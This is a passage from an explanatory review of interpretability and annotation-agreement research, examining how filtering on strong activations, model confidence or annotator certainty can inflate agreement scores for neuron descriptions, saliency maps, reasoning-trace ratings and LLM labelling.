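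Linear Explanations had the highest average and was the only one of the five methods designed to fit the whole range of activations. The two methods based on large language models averaged 0.12. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that these methods focus on top inputs, which makes their descriptions too specific to cover weaker activations, and that the quality of the descriptions also varies more from neuron to neuron.

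This fits the dog example, but the comparison does not isolate the cause. The methods differ in many other ways, and two of the study's authors developed Linear Explanations. The version tested also uses SigLIP, and its lead was clearest with priors that use SigLIP too. With a prior that did not, it still came first on both models, but by a smaller margin. On one model, it scored 0.178 against 0.158 for the runner-up, with standard errors of 0.011 and 0.013.

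### What weaker activations can add

A neuron's weaker activations can correspond to different concepts from its strongest ones, so a description based on its top inputs may be wrong for the rest. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) found that even neurons closely linked to one concept in language models also responded to others, and that each concept tended to have its own range of activation strengths, with little overlap. For example, a hypothetical neuron might have activations near 9 for dogs, near 5 for sofas and near 2 for rain. "Dogs" would describe the top range perfectly but be wrong for the other two.

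Haider and colleagues then changed the neurons' activations only within the range associated with one concept. This affected the target concept and damaged other concepts less than switching off whole neurons did, which suggests that activations outside the target range also affect the model's output.

The features of sparse autoencoders have a related weakness. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a common type of autoencoder that keeps only a fixed number of the highest-scoring features on each input and sets the rest to zero. It measures sensitivity, the chance that a feature active on one text stays active when the text is reworded without changing its meaning. This is close to measuring how often a feature is active when its concept is present.

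In GPT-2, an early language model, the sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.650 to 0.585 as the researchers enlarged the autoencoder and let it keep more features per input, while that of common features fell only from 0.998 to 0.956. In a separate experiment that varied the two settings independently, nearly all of the loss came from keeping more features per input. Raising the number kept from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity of rare features from 0.645 to 0.497.

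Huang and colleagues attribute this to the cutoff. Features barely above the cutoff dropped out of the active set after 94.1% of rewordings, while those furthest above it dropped out after 0.6%. A rare feature may therefore look coherent on its top examples, where it is far above the cutoff, but be inactive on many other texts with the same meaning. However, the study measured whether features stayed active, not whether people agreed with a description. Some features may also respond to particular wording, and these should drop out when the wording changes.

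### Do strong activations matter most?

A serious argument for judging descriptions on strong activations is that weak ones may hardly affect the model's output. If so, mismatches among the weak activations matter little, and the 30% in the dog example is misleadingly low.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, provide the most direct evidence for this. When they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert blocks of a 35-billion-parameter language model to zero at each step, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They report that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or strongly negative, below the 3rd.

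The share of neurons a model must keep varies a lot between models. In the forum post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured this share in 23 open models, limiting the rise in loss to the same 2.9% in each. Google's Gemma 3 models had to keep between 21.5% and 37.9% of their neurons, compared with 7.8% for the model that Tigges and colleagues used. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total.

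Even 7.8% is a much wider range than most descriptions are based on. A neuron kept on 7.8% of 50,000 inputs would have 3,900 important activations, and the top 100 would cover fewer than 3% of them. The top 3% of all 50,000 activations would be 1,500 inputs. These experiments support ignoring very weak activations, but not judging a description on the top 100.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in one language model have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activations. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends partly on how weak an activation can be and still count. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. In a smaller sample limited to strong activations, Cammarata estimates that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary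 mixtures. The two figures use different criteria, "one main job" and "not an arbitrary mixture", so the difference between them does not measure the effect of selecting strong activations.

Shone and Dunlap look at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute different concepts on different inputs, and how far the result extends to weak activations depends on how often the sample included them. A description of a neuron's inputs can also miss its effect. In one of their examples, a neuron adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, but an automated description of when it activates does not mention John.

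A description based on strong activations can still be useful if it works on new inputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons partly by reading the passages that activated them most strongly, then tested the neurons as detectors of harmful text. They generally did better than keyword search, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Tigges and colleagues gave descriptions to a language model, which could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. But random text is an easy comparison, because it seldom includes passages that contain the concept without activating the neuron, which would show that a description is too broad.

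Better evidence would come from removing a neuron's activations one band at a time, for example the top 1%, the next 9% and the rest, and measuring how much the output changes each time. Average loss is not enough, because a small average change can hide a large effect on a few inputs, and those inputs may be the important ones. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) lists novel and unexpected behaviour among the main reasons for studying a model's internals.

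With such measurements, researchers could weight each input by its effect instead of choosing a cutoff. Suppose that, for the dog feature, each of the top 100 images changes the output by 20 units, each of the other 500 dog images by 4, and each of the remaining 1,400 images by 1. Dog images then account for 4,000 of the 5,400 units, so the weighted score is 74%. This is well above the unweighted 30% but well below the 100% from the top images alone.

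## Filters on the model's own confidence

Model confidence describes a model's whole answer, unlike a feature's activation, which describes one unit. Some models are more likely to have relied on the evidence a person would look for when they are confident, which makes filtering by confidence appealing, but other models are not.

### Comparing heat maps with the regions people mark

Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Interest*, developed a way to compare heat maps with human annotations over many predictions at once. The method turns each heat map into a region by keeping only its highest values. If S is that region and G is the region people marked, it computes:

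IoU = area in both S and G / area in either

share of the marked region that the heat map covers = area in both / area of G

share of the heat map inside the marked region = area in both / area of S

Suppose a box around a dog contains 100 image patches, and the heat map highlights 50 patches, 40 of them inside the box. IoU is only 40 / 110 = 36%, even though 80% of the highlighted patches are inside the box and so mostly cover a part of the dog, such as its face.

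Boggust and colleagues then combined these numbers with whether the model's answer was right, which gave eight patterns:

| Heat map | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Closely matches the marked region | Human aligned | Confuser |
| Covers part of the marked region and little else | Sufficient subset | Insufficient subset |
| Covers the marked region and its surroundings | Context dependent | Context confusion |
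| Mostly misses the marked region | Sufficient context | Distractor |

Keeping only correct answers removes the last column but leaves the "sufficient context" cases, in which the answer is right but the heat map highlights the wrong region. In one example, the heat map for a correctly identified snowmobile highlighted a helmet. In another, a skin lesion classifier correctly answered "benign" because of artefacts in the photographs. In that data set, the artefacts appeared only with benign lesions, but in a clinic they could also appear with malignant ones. A dermatologist told the researchers "I would discard the model" after seeing how many images had heat maps outside the lesion.

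A confidence filter might not remove such cases either. An artefact that appears only with benign lesions perfectly predicts the benign label in the data set, so it could make the classifier very confident. Boggust and colleagues did not report overlap by confidence level.

Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, in *Explanation Alignment*, averaged overlap across all of a model's predictions, right and wrong. Besides IoU, they used the pointing game, which counts a hit when the highest point of the heat map is inside the marked region. They trained one classifier to detect smiles in photographs where hair colour nearly gave the answer away. It was right on 93.6% of test photographs with a similar bias, but only 66.2% of photographs where hair colour did not predict smiling. On the biased test photographs, its heat maps never hit the mouth, so any subset of them, including the classifier's most confident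 cases, also scores 0%.

The score also depends on which region people mark. Three other smile classifiers had accuracies of 92% to 93%, but their heat maps hit the mouth in 84.0%, 0.2% and 39.0% of photographs. The second classifier's maps peaked on the nose in more than half the photographs. Across 195 image classifiers, Bang and colleagues found that some accurate models had low overlap and some less accurate ones had high overlap. Filtering by correctness therefore doesn't guarantee a good match with human annotations.

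### Overlap at different levels of confidence

The most direct evidence on confidence comes from radiology, where *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) compared heat maps with radiologists' annotations of the same images. Grad-CAM, a widely used heat-map method, tended to locate abnormalities better when the model was more confident. Keeping only confident cases should therefore increase the overlap between heat maps and annotations. Case difficulty may explain part of this correlation, since Grad-CAM fell furthest behind radiologists on abnormalities that were small or had complex shapes, which are probably also harder to detect.

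The direction can also depend on the model, as Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, found. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on radiographs from one American hospital, then tested both there, at Stanford and in Hanoi. A model "flags" a finding, such as an enlarged heart, when its score for that finding passes a threshold. This table gives the pointing-game results for 827 findings that radiologists had outlined on the Stanford images:

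| Model | Hits, all outlined findings | Hits, flagged findings | Selection gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 54.1% | 68.7% | 14.6 |
| Vision transformer | 36.8% | 15.1% | −21.7 |

Based on the published counts, coverage was at most 31% for the convolutional network and 42% for the transformer. The negative gap may be due more to the heat-map method than to the transformer, because Grad-CAM's maps for the transformer agreed poorly with those from two other methods.

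Every outlined finding is present, so this filter keeps exactly the findings the model got right. False flags are confident mistakes, but they drop out of the score because annotators had nothing to outline. At Stanford, 226 of the convolutional network's 480 flags were false. If each of those counted as a miss, the network's hit rate over all flags would be about 36% instead of 68.7%.

Chapagai and colleagues also used a coarser measure that includes false flags. They divided the share of the heat map that falls on the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupies. Among flagged findings, this measure was almost unrelated to confidence in either model, with rank correlations no stronger than 0.15. False flags usually scored about as well as correct ones. The researchers explain that a confident false flag comes from strong evidence for the finding, and that evidence lies in the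 chest too.

For the convolutional network, the link between heat map and confidence is exact. Before Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, the map satisfies:

sum of the heat map = number of positions × (score for the finding − a constant)

A higher score therefore always means a larger total, but the equation puts no limit on where in the image the high values are.

Confidence did help identify errors. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's flags were false. That share fell to 42.1% in the more confident half of the flags, and to 50.3% in the half with the most chest-centred heat maps. A confidence filter can therefore help catch wrong answers without selecting more plausible explanations.

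Individual images are weak evidence about whether higher confidence goes with better overlap. *SHAMSUL* (2023) includes a chest image with a prediction probability of 0.93 and an IoU of 0.18, and another with a probability of 0.63 and an IoU of 0.32. But the second image had the best overlap in its class, so any other image would have compared badly with it.

Annotator disagreement may explain some of the link between confidence and overlap. *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* (2024) found in three data sets of subjective labels that models tend to be less confident where annotators disagree.

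### Explanations that convince people of wrong answers

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), an early study, measured how convincing explanations are rather than how well they overlap with annotations. Participants saw a model's prediction with an explanation and said whether they thought the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM heat maps on bird photographs, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones.

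Filtering by correctness would barely change that score. If the model were right on 80% of photographs, participants would believe 71.4% of all its predictions, so the selection gap would be only 1 point.

In a second task, participants saw unnamed heat maps for four species and tried to pick the correct one. They succeeded 71.2% of the time when the model's prediction was correct and 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. For the same model with 80% accuracy, counting only correct predictions would raise the success rate by 9 points, from 62% to 71%. The size of this increase can therefore depend heavily on what researchers ask people to judge.

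Kim and colleagues also found almost no correlation between participants' confidence in a prediction and how well the heat map located the object. A filter that improves overlap may therefore not make the explanations more convincing. The study tested older methods with 50 participants per task, most of whom knew little about machine learning.

### The Filtered Reasoning Score

Pathak and colleagues rate the quality of a language model's written reasoning with a Filtered Reasoning Score, which counts only the traces in which the model was most confident. They tested nine open models on six benchmarks covering mathematics, graduate-level science and common sense.

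The researchers sampled 16 reasoning traces per problem. A language model writes a trace one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns each token a probability. Most tokens are easy to predict, so Pathak and colleagues used only the least likely ones:

confidence of a trace = average probability of the least likely 10% of its tokens

They then pooled a model's traces from all the problems in a benchmark, ranked them by confidence and kept the top 10%. GPT-4o-mini, another language model, rated a sample of these from 1 to 5 on faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality. The final score is the average rating, rescaled to 0–100.

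"Faithfulness" here means that the text is consistent and has no unexplained leaps, not that it reflects how the model reached its answer. The score is therefore closer to plausibility. GPT-4o-mini rated within one point of a human annotator 78% of the time, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.73.

This table shows each model's average over the six benchmarks. The last column is the selection gap between the top 10% and all traces.

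| Model | All traces | Top 50% | Top 10% | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B (distilled) | 63.1 | 72.2 | 79.9 | 16.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B (distilled) | 77.1 | 85.7 | 88.5 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 71.9 | 74.0 | 76.3 | 4.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 62.8 | 58.7 | 63.1 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 74.4 | 76.9 | 73.8 | −0.6 |
| Phi-4 | 75.0 | 73.4 | 74.2 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.2 | 67.5 | 68.1 | −5.1 |
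| Phi-4-Reasoning | 77.4 | 81.5 | 69.7 | −7.7 |
| Gemma-7B | 41.7 | 40.1 | 26.3 | −15.4 |

The average gap between scores on confident traces and scores on all traces is only 0.4 points, but for individual models it ranges from −15.4 to 16.8. Gaps of a point or less mean little, because the scores on all traces come from a separate sample. The larger gaps show that no single correction could convert a score on confident traces into a score on all traces.

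Phi-4-Reasoning also shows that a mild filter and a strict one can have opposite effects. Its score rises from 77.4 on all traces to 81.5 on the top half, then falls to 69.7 on the top tenth. Pathak and colleagues attribute the fall to repetitive text. In their examples, the model solves the problem in a few lines and then repeats phrases such as "We'll produce answer" for thousands of characters.

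Repetition inflates this confidence measure because repeated tokens are easy to predict. Suppose a solution has 200 tokens with an average probability of 0.85, and the least likely 10% (20 tokens) average 0.30, so its confidence is 0.30. If the model then adds 1,800 repeated tokens, each more likely than any in the solution, the least likely 10% of the longer trace is the whole original solution. Confidence rises to 0.85, although the reasoning is the same.

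This may not explain the whole drop. The largest drop was on the commonsense benchmark, from 65.6 to 33.4, but the published examples come from three other benchmarks. On one of those, graduate-level science, the filter raised the model's score.

Checking accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because Phi-4-Reasoning was correct on 79.3% of the traces in its top 10%, the highest rate of the nine models.

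To control for question difficulty, Pathak and colleagues also compared each model's most confident trace with a random one of its other 15 traces for the same question, using 50 questions per benchmark. The confident trace scored 7.6 points higher on average for the smaller DeepSeek model but 13.4 points lower for Phi-4-Reasoning, and it scored lower for five of the nine models. These differences cannot come from a filter that favours easy questions.

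### Two correlations that seem to show inflation

Pathak and colleagues also ranked the nine models on four mathematics benchmarks using a process reward model, a separate model that judges whether each step of a trace is valid. The rank correlation with their Filtered Reasoning Score was 0.15 when the process reward model scored all traces and 0.78 when it scored only the confident ones.

These numbers could be mistaken for proof that two scorers agree much better on confident cases. But the Filtered Reasoning Score used only the top 10% of traces in both comparisons:

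| Process reward model scored | GPT-4o-mini rated | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All traces | Top 10% | 0.15 |
| Top 10% | Top 10% | 0.78 |

The first comparison changes both the scorer and the set of traces, while the second changes only the scorer. To find out whether the filter raises agreement between the scorers, we would need a comparison in which both score all traces, which the paper does not report.

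Changing only which traces are used can produce a low correlation between rankings. Across all six benchmarks, GPT-4o-mini's ranking of the models on all traces correlated at only 0.45 with its ranking on the top 10% by confidence. Phi-4-Reasoning, for example, ranked first on all traces but sixth on the confident ones.

Both correlations also compare rankings of nine models, so neither measures agreement on individual traces. Two scorers could rank the models alike and still disagree about many traces.

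### When confident cases are the right ones to measure

Pathak and colleagues defend their filter by pointing out that deployed systems often choose which output to use by its confidence. An average over all traces would give weight to many that no user will ever see. The argument for reporting only confident cases needs three premises:

1. The system shows or acts on an answer only when its confidence passes a threshold.
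2. The study used the same confidence measure and threshold, on the same kind of cases.
3. The claim covers only those cases.

If all three hold, the kept cases are all the cases the claim is about, so the subset score is the population score. The claim is then unaffected by how badly explanations match human judgement below the threshold.

The first premise fails if people also see explanations for cases below the confidence threshold. For example, a hospital might have a doctor take over whenever the model is unsure. If the doctor still sees the model's heat map, they are seeing the kind of explanation the study left out.

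The second premise fails for some of the systems Pathak and colleagues have in mind. They select the top 10% from the traces for all questions pooled together, which leaves about 36% of the questions without a trace. A system that answers every question with its most confident trace has to use traces for those questions too. The test with 50 questions per benchmark measured the quality of each question's most confident trace. For the smaller DeepSeek model, these traces averaged 69.9, compared with 79.9 for the pooled top 10%. The pooled score was higher for seven of the nine models, by about 3 to 10 points.

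The same threshold can select different cases in a new setting. Chapagai and colleagues trained a convolutional network whose threshold for oedema (fluid in the lungs) detected 42.4% of true cases at the training hospital but 0.8% at Stanford. An agreement score for the oedema cases flagged at the training hospital would describe almost none of the oedema cases at Stanford.

Whether the third premise holds depends on how researchers word their conclusion. Pathak and colleagues meet it when they say that their score does not estimate average quality over all traces. The premise fails if a summary then describes the models' reasoning in general.

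### Systems that abstain

Selective prediction applies the first premise, usually by passing cases below the confidence threshold to a person. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) describes such systems by their coverage and selective accuracy, which is the share of answered cases they get right.

Selective accuracy is the share of correct answers among only the cases a model answers, so it scores answers rather than explanations. Designers often set a target for it and then try to have the model answer as many cases as possible. Skirzyński and colleagues tested this on images of completed Sudoku boards. A concept bottleneck model predicted 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and combined them to decide whether the board was valid. With a target of 99%, it answered 79.8% of the boards without help, while an ordinary neural network answered only 2.6%.

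When the researchers reduced the image resolution, the concept model's coverage fell to 58.8% with the same 99% target. The model now left twice as many boards to people, but a reader who saw only the target would not know this. This is one reason to plot agreement against coverage.

The same idea applies to a language model that rates explanations in place of people. This judge gives a rating only when its confidence passes a threshold, and the aim is to guarantee a minimum level of agreement with human raters on those cases. In an invented example, people label 500 cases, and the judge's confidence passes the threshold on 200. The judge matches the human label on 188 of those, or 94%. With 95% confidence, its agreement with people on cases above the threshold is then at least 90%.

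This guarantee depends on new cases resembling the 500 and on the researchers fixing the threshold in advance. If they try several thresholds on the same cases and keep the most convenient one, the bound is too optimistic. One remedy is to test the thresholds in a planned order, from strictest to loosest, and use the last one that passes before the first failure.

The guarantee does not cover the 300 cases below the threshold. A study that relies on the judge can have people rate those cases, so that every explanation still receives a rating. If the researchers drop them, they are again filtering by confidence, using the judge's confidence instead of the model's.

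### From "agrees when confident" to "uses human concepts"

Suppose a study finds that heat maps hit the marked beak in 90% of the bird photographs on which a classifier was at least 95% confident. This doesn't establish that the classifier uses the human concept "beak". The hit rate could differ on the other photographs, and even if it were 90% on every photograph, it would describe only where the heat maps peak, not how the classifier works.

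A heat map may not show what the classifier relied on, even if it overlaps well with radiologists' boxes. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) compares PACE, a method for locating findings in radiographs, with class activation maps, which are closely related to Grad-CAM. PACE's maps overlapped more with radiologists' boxes when the criterion for a match was loose, but they reflected the classifier's behaviour less well for all three classifiers tested. Choosing a method by its overlap score could therefore mean choosing the less faithful explanation.

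Even a faithful heat map would identify only a region. Bang and colleagues point out that a model could recognise apples by their red colour alone. Such a model could be very confident, and its heat maps would fall on the apple every time, but it would fail on green apples.

Concept bottleneck models compute the answer from named concepts, but they may still have this problem because their concept scores can carry other information, which researchers call leakage. Skirzyński and colleagues showed this with a model they trained to classify pictures of robots, using concept labels that another model had produced. Its accuracy fell from 71.9% to 53.6% when they replaced its uncertain concept scores with the true values, although more accurate scores should have helped.

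The researchers then rounded the model's own concept scores to "present" or "absent". This didn't change which concepts the model marked as present, but accuracy fell by a similar amount. The model had therefore relied on small differences between scores, such as 0.7 and 0.9, that don't affect whether a concept counts as present. When the researchers instead trained the model on correct labels for the concepts that determined the robot's type, replacing uncertain scores with true values raised its accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%.

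A confidence filter cannot detect leakage, because information hidden in the scores can make an answer more confident as well as more accurate. Changing the concept is a better test. If a classifier uses beaks, altering only the beak in a photograph should change the classifier's scores predictably. Researchers would also need to try this on photographs below the confidence threshold, because the classifier may rely on the beak only when it is clearly visible.

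## Leaving out cases that people find unclear

Annotators are often unsure about a blurred or half-hidden bird, but concept datasets rarely keep a record of that doubt, because the people who build them usually remove it before anyone computes an agreement score. They have four common ways to do so:

| Method | What happens to an unclear case | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty threshold | Researchers drop it if the annotator's certainty rating is too low | Falls |
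| Dropping disputed cases | Researchers drop it if annotators gave different labels | Falls |
| Majority vote | It stays, with the label that most annotators chose | 100% |
| Class-level label | It stays, with the label typical of its class, such as the bird's species | 100% |

A majority vote can raise an agreement score without removing any cases. Suppose five annotators label an image independently, and each has a 90% chance of marking water as present. If the explanation also marks water as present, it has a 90% chance of matching any one annotator and a 99% chance of matching the majority. If each annotator instead has a 60% chance of marking water as present, those chances are 60% and 68%. A score against majority labels therefore overstates how often an explanation would match an individual reader, though the majority may well be closer to the truth than one person.

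### Species labels in place of photograph labels

Aysel and colleagues' bird photographs, which have 112 concepts, come from CUB, the standard dataset for testing concept bottleneck models. It covers 200 species. One crowd worker judged each photograph for 312 attributes and rated each judgement from 1 (not visible) to 4 (definitely).

Most researchers use a 2020 version by Koh and colleagues, who gave every photograph of a species the same labels. They marked a concept as present if annotators had seen it in most photographs of that species, and they removed concepts that were present in too few species, which left 112.

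*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared these species labels with the original judgements. The two agreed on about 82% of photograph-concept pairs. Some mismatches arise because the bird's pose hides a part that the species normally shows. In nearly two thirds of the mismatches, though, the annotator saw a concept that the species label marks as absent. For example, if only the males of a species had a red crown and males appeared in 40% of its photographs, the species label would be "absent", which is wrong for every male.

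The choice of labels has a large effect on measured agreement. Saralajew and colleagues trained one standard bottleneck model on each set of labels and scored both models against both sets:

| Model trained on | Match with species labels | Match with photograph labels |
|---|---|---|
| Species labels | 94.6% | 81.1% |
| Photograph labels | 84.1% | 80.0% |

The model in the top row scores 13.5 points lower when the researchers compare its output with what annotators saw in each photograph. The researchers dropped no cases, so this is not a selection gap, but a reader who saw only the 94.6% would be misled in much the same way. A model can score highly against species labels without using the beak, because recognising the species from any cue is enough to determine all 112 labels.

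The bottom row gives some support to the cleaned labels. The model in that row never saw species labels in training, yet it matched them 4 points more often than it matched the labels it was trained on. Errors by individual annotators probably explain part of this difference, since a majority vote over a species removes many of them.

### A certainty threshold on the bird labels

If the mismatches came from unsure annotators, most should disappear when only the most certain judgements are kept. Saralajew and colleagues tested this by raising the certainty threshold step by step. The strictest setting kept about 55% of the pairs and raised agreement between species labels and photograph labels from about 82% to 84%, a selection gap of only 2 points. Agreement on the excluded pairs must have been about 80%. Mismatches can remain because an annotator can be completely certain that a particular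 bird has a red crown when most of its species do not.

The strictest threshold also made the labels less useful. In a separate test, Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers to name the species from the annotators' concept labels alone. The best accuracy was 37.5% with all the labels and about 25% with only the most certain ones. The researchers kept every photograph in the test but left blank any concept label below the threshold. Accuracy therefore fell because the classifiers had less information about each bird, which shows that many judgements people were unsure about still helped to identify the species.

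Saralajew and colleagues also used a certainty filter when testing where a model finds its concepts. They built a model in which each concept score comes from one small patch of the image, then checked whether that patch was near the right part of the bird. They scored a concept only if it was present, the part was visible, the annotator's certainty was 3 or 4, and the model had predicted the concept, so the test filtered on both annotator certainty and model correctness.

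Even on these favourable cases, a model trained on species labels often located concepts in the wrong place. Its patch was within about 34 pixels of the right part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts, in images 224 pixels wide. Apparently the model used the head, which helps to identify the species, as evidence for concepts elsewhere on the bird. For a model trained on photograph labels, the figures were 59% and 46%. Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge that their filter excludes false positives, but they report no score without it, so the size and direction of any selection gap are unknown.

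### Clear and ambiguous texts

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, measured how much ambiguity affects agreement between language models and people. They took one concept, such as negative campaigning or fiscal policy, from each of 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts per study. The three researchers, all doctoral students, labelled every text without discussing it. Thirteen language models labelled the same texts using the same written instructions.

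The researchers set aside one of the three people's labels, then called a text clear if the other two people gave it the same label and ambiguous if they disagreed. They compared each model with the labels they had set aside. They repeated this for each of the three people and averaged the results.

The third person is necessary because annotators make mistakes. Suppose three annotators and a model label 1,000 equally difficult texts, and each independently gets 80% right. If "clear" means that all three annotators agree, 520 texts are clear, and the model matches the annotators on 79% of them. On the other 480, it matches any given annotator only 56% of the time. Since the texts are equally difficult, the 23-point difference comes entirely from the annotators' mistakes, which are more common among the texts they disagree on. The model loses points when it doesn't repeat those mistakes.

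If two annotators sort the texts and the third provides the label for scoring, the difference disappears. The third annotator labels 80% of the texts correctly in both groups, so the model agrees with that annotator on 68% of the texts in each.

With this safeguard, Nakamura and colleagues still found a large difference:

| Studies | Agreement on clear texts | Agreement on ambiguous texts |
|---|---|---|
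| Seven with higher human agreement | about 89% | about 66% |
| Seven with lower human agreement | about 81% | about 65% |

The models also disagreed more with one another on texts that divided the annotators. In the first group of studies, two randomly chosen models gave different labels 7.5% of the time when all three annotators agreed and 25% of the time when they did not. Independent mistakes by annotators cannot explain these results. Shared habits might explain some of them, because three doctoral students who work together may read a text the same way for reasons other readers would not share.

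Leaving out the ambiguous texts would still have changed the overall score very little. In the first group of studies, two people agreed on about 87% of texts, so the filter would exclude the other 13%. With a 23-point difference in agreement, the selection gap is 3 points. In the second group, the filter would exclude 25%, for a gap of 4 points. If people had disagreed on half the cases, the gap would be much larger with the same two agreement rates.

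### Why chance-corrected scores are hard to compare

Many of these studies report Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works with any number of raters:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Alpha has the same scale as kappa and also depends heavily on how common the concept is. In two studies in the replication by Nakamura and colleagues, pairs of people agreed on 87.3% of texts about climate security and 88.0% of texts about fiscal policy, but alpha was 0.43 for climate security and 0.73 for fiscal policy. Few of the climate texts contained the concept, so chance agreement was higher.

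A filter that removes disputed cases usually changes how common the concept is among those that remain. In the following invented example, most clear texts plainly lack the concept:

| Texts | Both say present | They differ | Both say absent | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 clear | 20 | 40 | 740 | 95% | 0.47 |
| 200 unclear | 80 | 40 | 80 | 80% | 0.60 |

The 40 mismatches in each row split evenly between the two sides. Percent agreement is higher on the clear texts and kappa is higher on the unclear ones, so a researcher could report either group as the better one.

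Computing alpha from the same annotators whose agreement was used to sort the texts is even worse. On texts where all three annotators agree, alpha is always 1. On texts where they split two to one, only one of the three pairs agrees, so observed disagreement is two thirds. Chance disagreement is at most about one half, which makes alpha −0.33 or lower. The sorting rule produces these values, so they contain no information about the texts.

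### Political arguments that divided the models

In *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) report a much sharper contrast between confident and ambiguous cases, but they sorted the cases by the models' certainty. Twenty-two language models judged whether each of 23,228 arguments from *Question Time*, a British television debate programme, was political. The researchers then selected 1,000 arguments and had three crowd workers label each one. A group of 12 models almost always gave the same answer on 800 of these arguments and split about evenly on the other 200.

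The median alpha between a model and the majority human label was 0.42 on the confident arguments. Robinson and colleagues describe it as consistently negative on the ambiguous ones, where the models disagreed with each other. Human ambiguity cannot explain most of this drop, because alpha among the crowd workers fell only from 0.32 to 0.26.

Much of the drop follows from how the researchers chose the 200 arguments. If the 12 models' answers split evenly on an argument, about half of them will match the human label, whatever it is. Average agreement on these arguments therefore had to be close to 50%.

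The negative values seem to come from models that gave nearly every ambiguous argument the same label. The published scores imply that the 22 models' combined answer was the same for all 200 arguments and matched the human label on 44.5% of them. Cohen's kappa would then be 0, but alpha is −0.38 because alpha estimates chance agreement from the model and human labels pooled together. GPT-4o matched people on 57% of the ambiguous arguments. By the same calculation its alpha would be slightly positive, so "consistently negative" is a little too strong.

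In a second task, people chose the more left-wing or right-wing argument from each pair. The researchers turned these choices into a ranking of 100 arguments and compared it with each model's ranking. The abstract gives an alpha of 0.86 for the best model, which matches Claude 3.5 Haiku's score on pairs where both the models and the people were confident. On all the pairs, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 0.73.

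The filter did not raise every score. The score for the combined ranking of the 12 models fell from 0.80 on all pairs to 0.69 on the confident ones, even though the models' own confidence was half of the filter. The abstract also presents an alpha of 0.578 as agreement between humans and models, but the body of the paper reports it as agreement among the models on the 800 confident arguments. Someone who read only the abstract would mistake two scores from selected cases for general ones.

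The 1,000 labels cannot be used to calculate a score for the full set of arguments, because arguments on which the models leaned one way but were not nearly unanimous had no chance of being selected.

### Confident raters and unanimous models

In a study of short stories, people and GPT-5 agreed very often when both were certain. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) asked people which of two stories was more similar to a third, and gave GPT-5 the same 100 sets. GPT-5 matched the human choices on 81% of all sets and on 92.8% of the 69 sets where it reported the highest confidence, a selection gap of about 12 points. This implies about 55% agreement on the other 31 sets, where guessing would give 50%.

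When the human was also fully confident, agreement reached 97.0%. But the researchers selected cases by the confidence of the same person whose answer they scored, so this design lacks the safeguard of a separate annotator. Agreement also did not consistently rise with human confidence. When GPT-5 gave its second-highest rating, it did no better than chance against confident people and somewhat better against unsure ones, though these groups were small.

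Thennal D K and Hatzel warn that a confidence cutoff probably favours easier sets. They used one in part of their main analysis, then repeated that part without it and found the same trends. The filter in *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) selects for agreement more directly. When only cases whose label two judge models had confirmed were kept, agreement with people rose from 73.3% to 84.6%, but the annotators were hardly any more confident about those cases.

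Keeping only the cases a rater is certain about may not raise agreement at all if people understand the labels differently. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, asked two human raters and five language models whether later papers had answered each of 90 astronomy questions. Kappa between the two human raters, a non-expert and a professional annotation team, was only 0.17. Kappa between the professionals and the main model judge was 0.26 on all 90 questions and 0.11 on the 31 the professionals were most confident about.

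With so few questions, the fall from 0.26 to 0.11 could easily be chance, but there is no sign of the rise a certainty filter is supposed to produce. Mao blames the answer categories, which left raters to decide how much progress counts as an answer. A rater with a firm personal standard can be sure of every judgement and still disagree with everyone else.

Nakamura and colleagues found that clearer definitions can settle some of these disputes. They wrote new instructions for a concept with one of the lowest rates of human agreement, with explicit rules about what to include and exclude. Alpha among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on the same 100 texts. Some of the rise may have come from the three people reading the texts a second time, or from their having written the new rules themselves. Even so, many texts that a filter would have discarded as ambiguous seem to have been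 clear enough once the concept was well defined.

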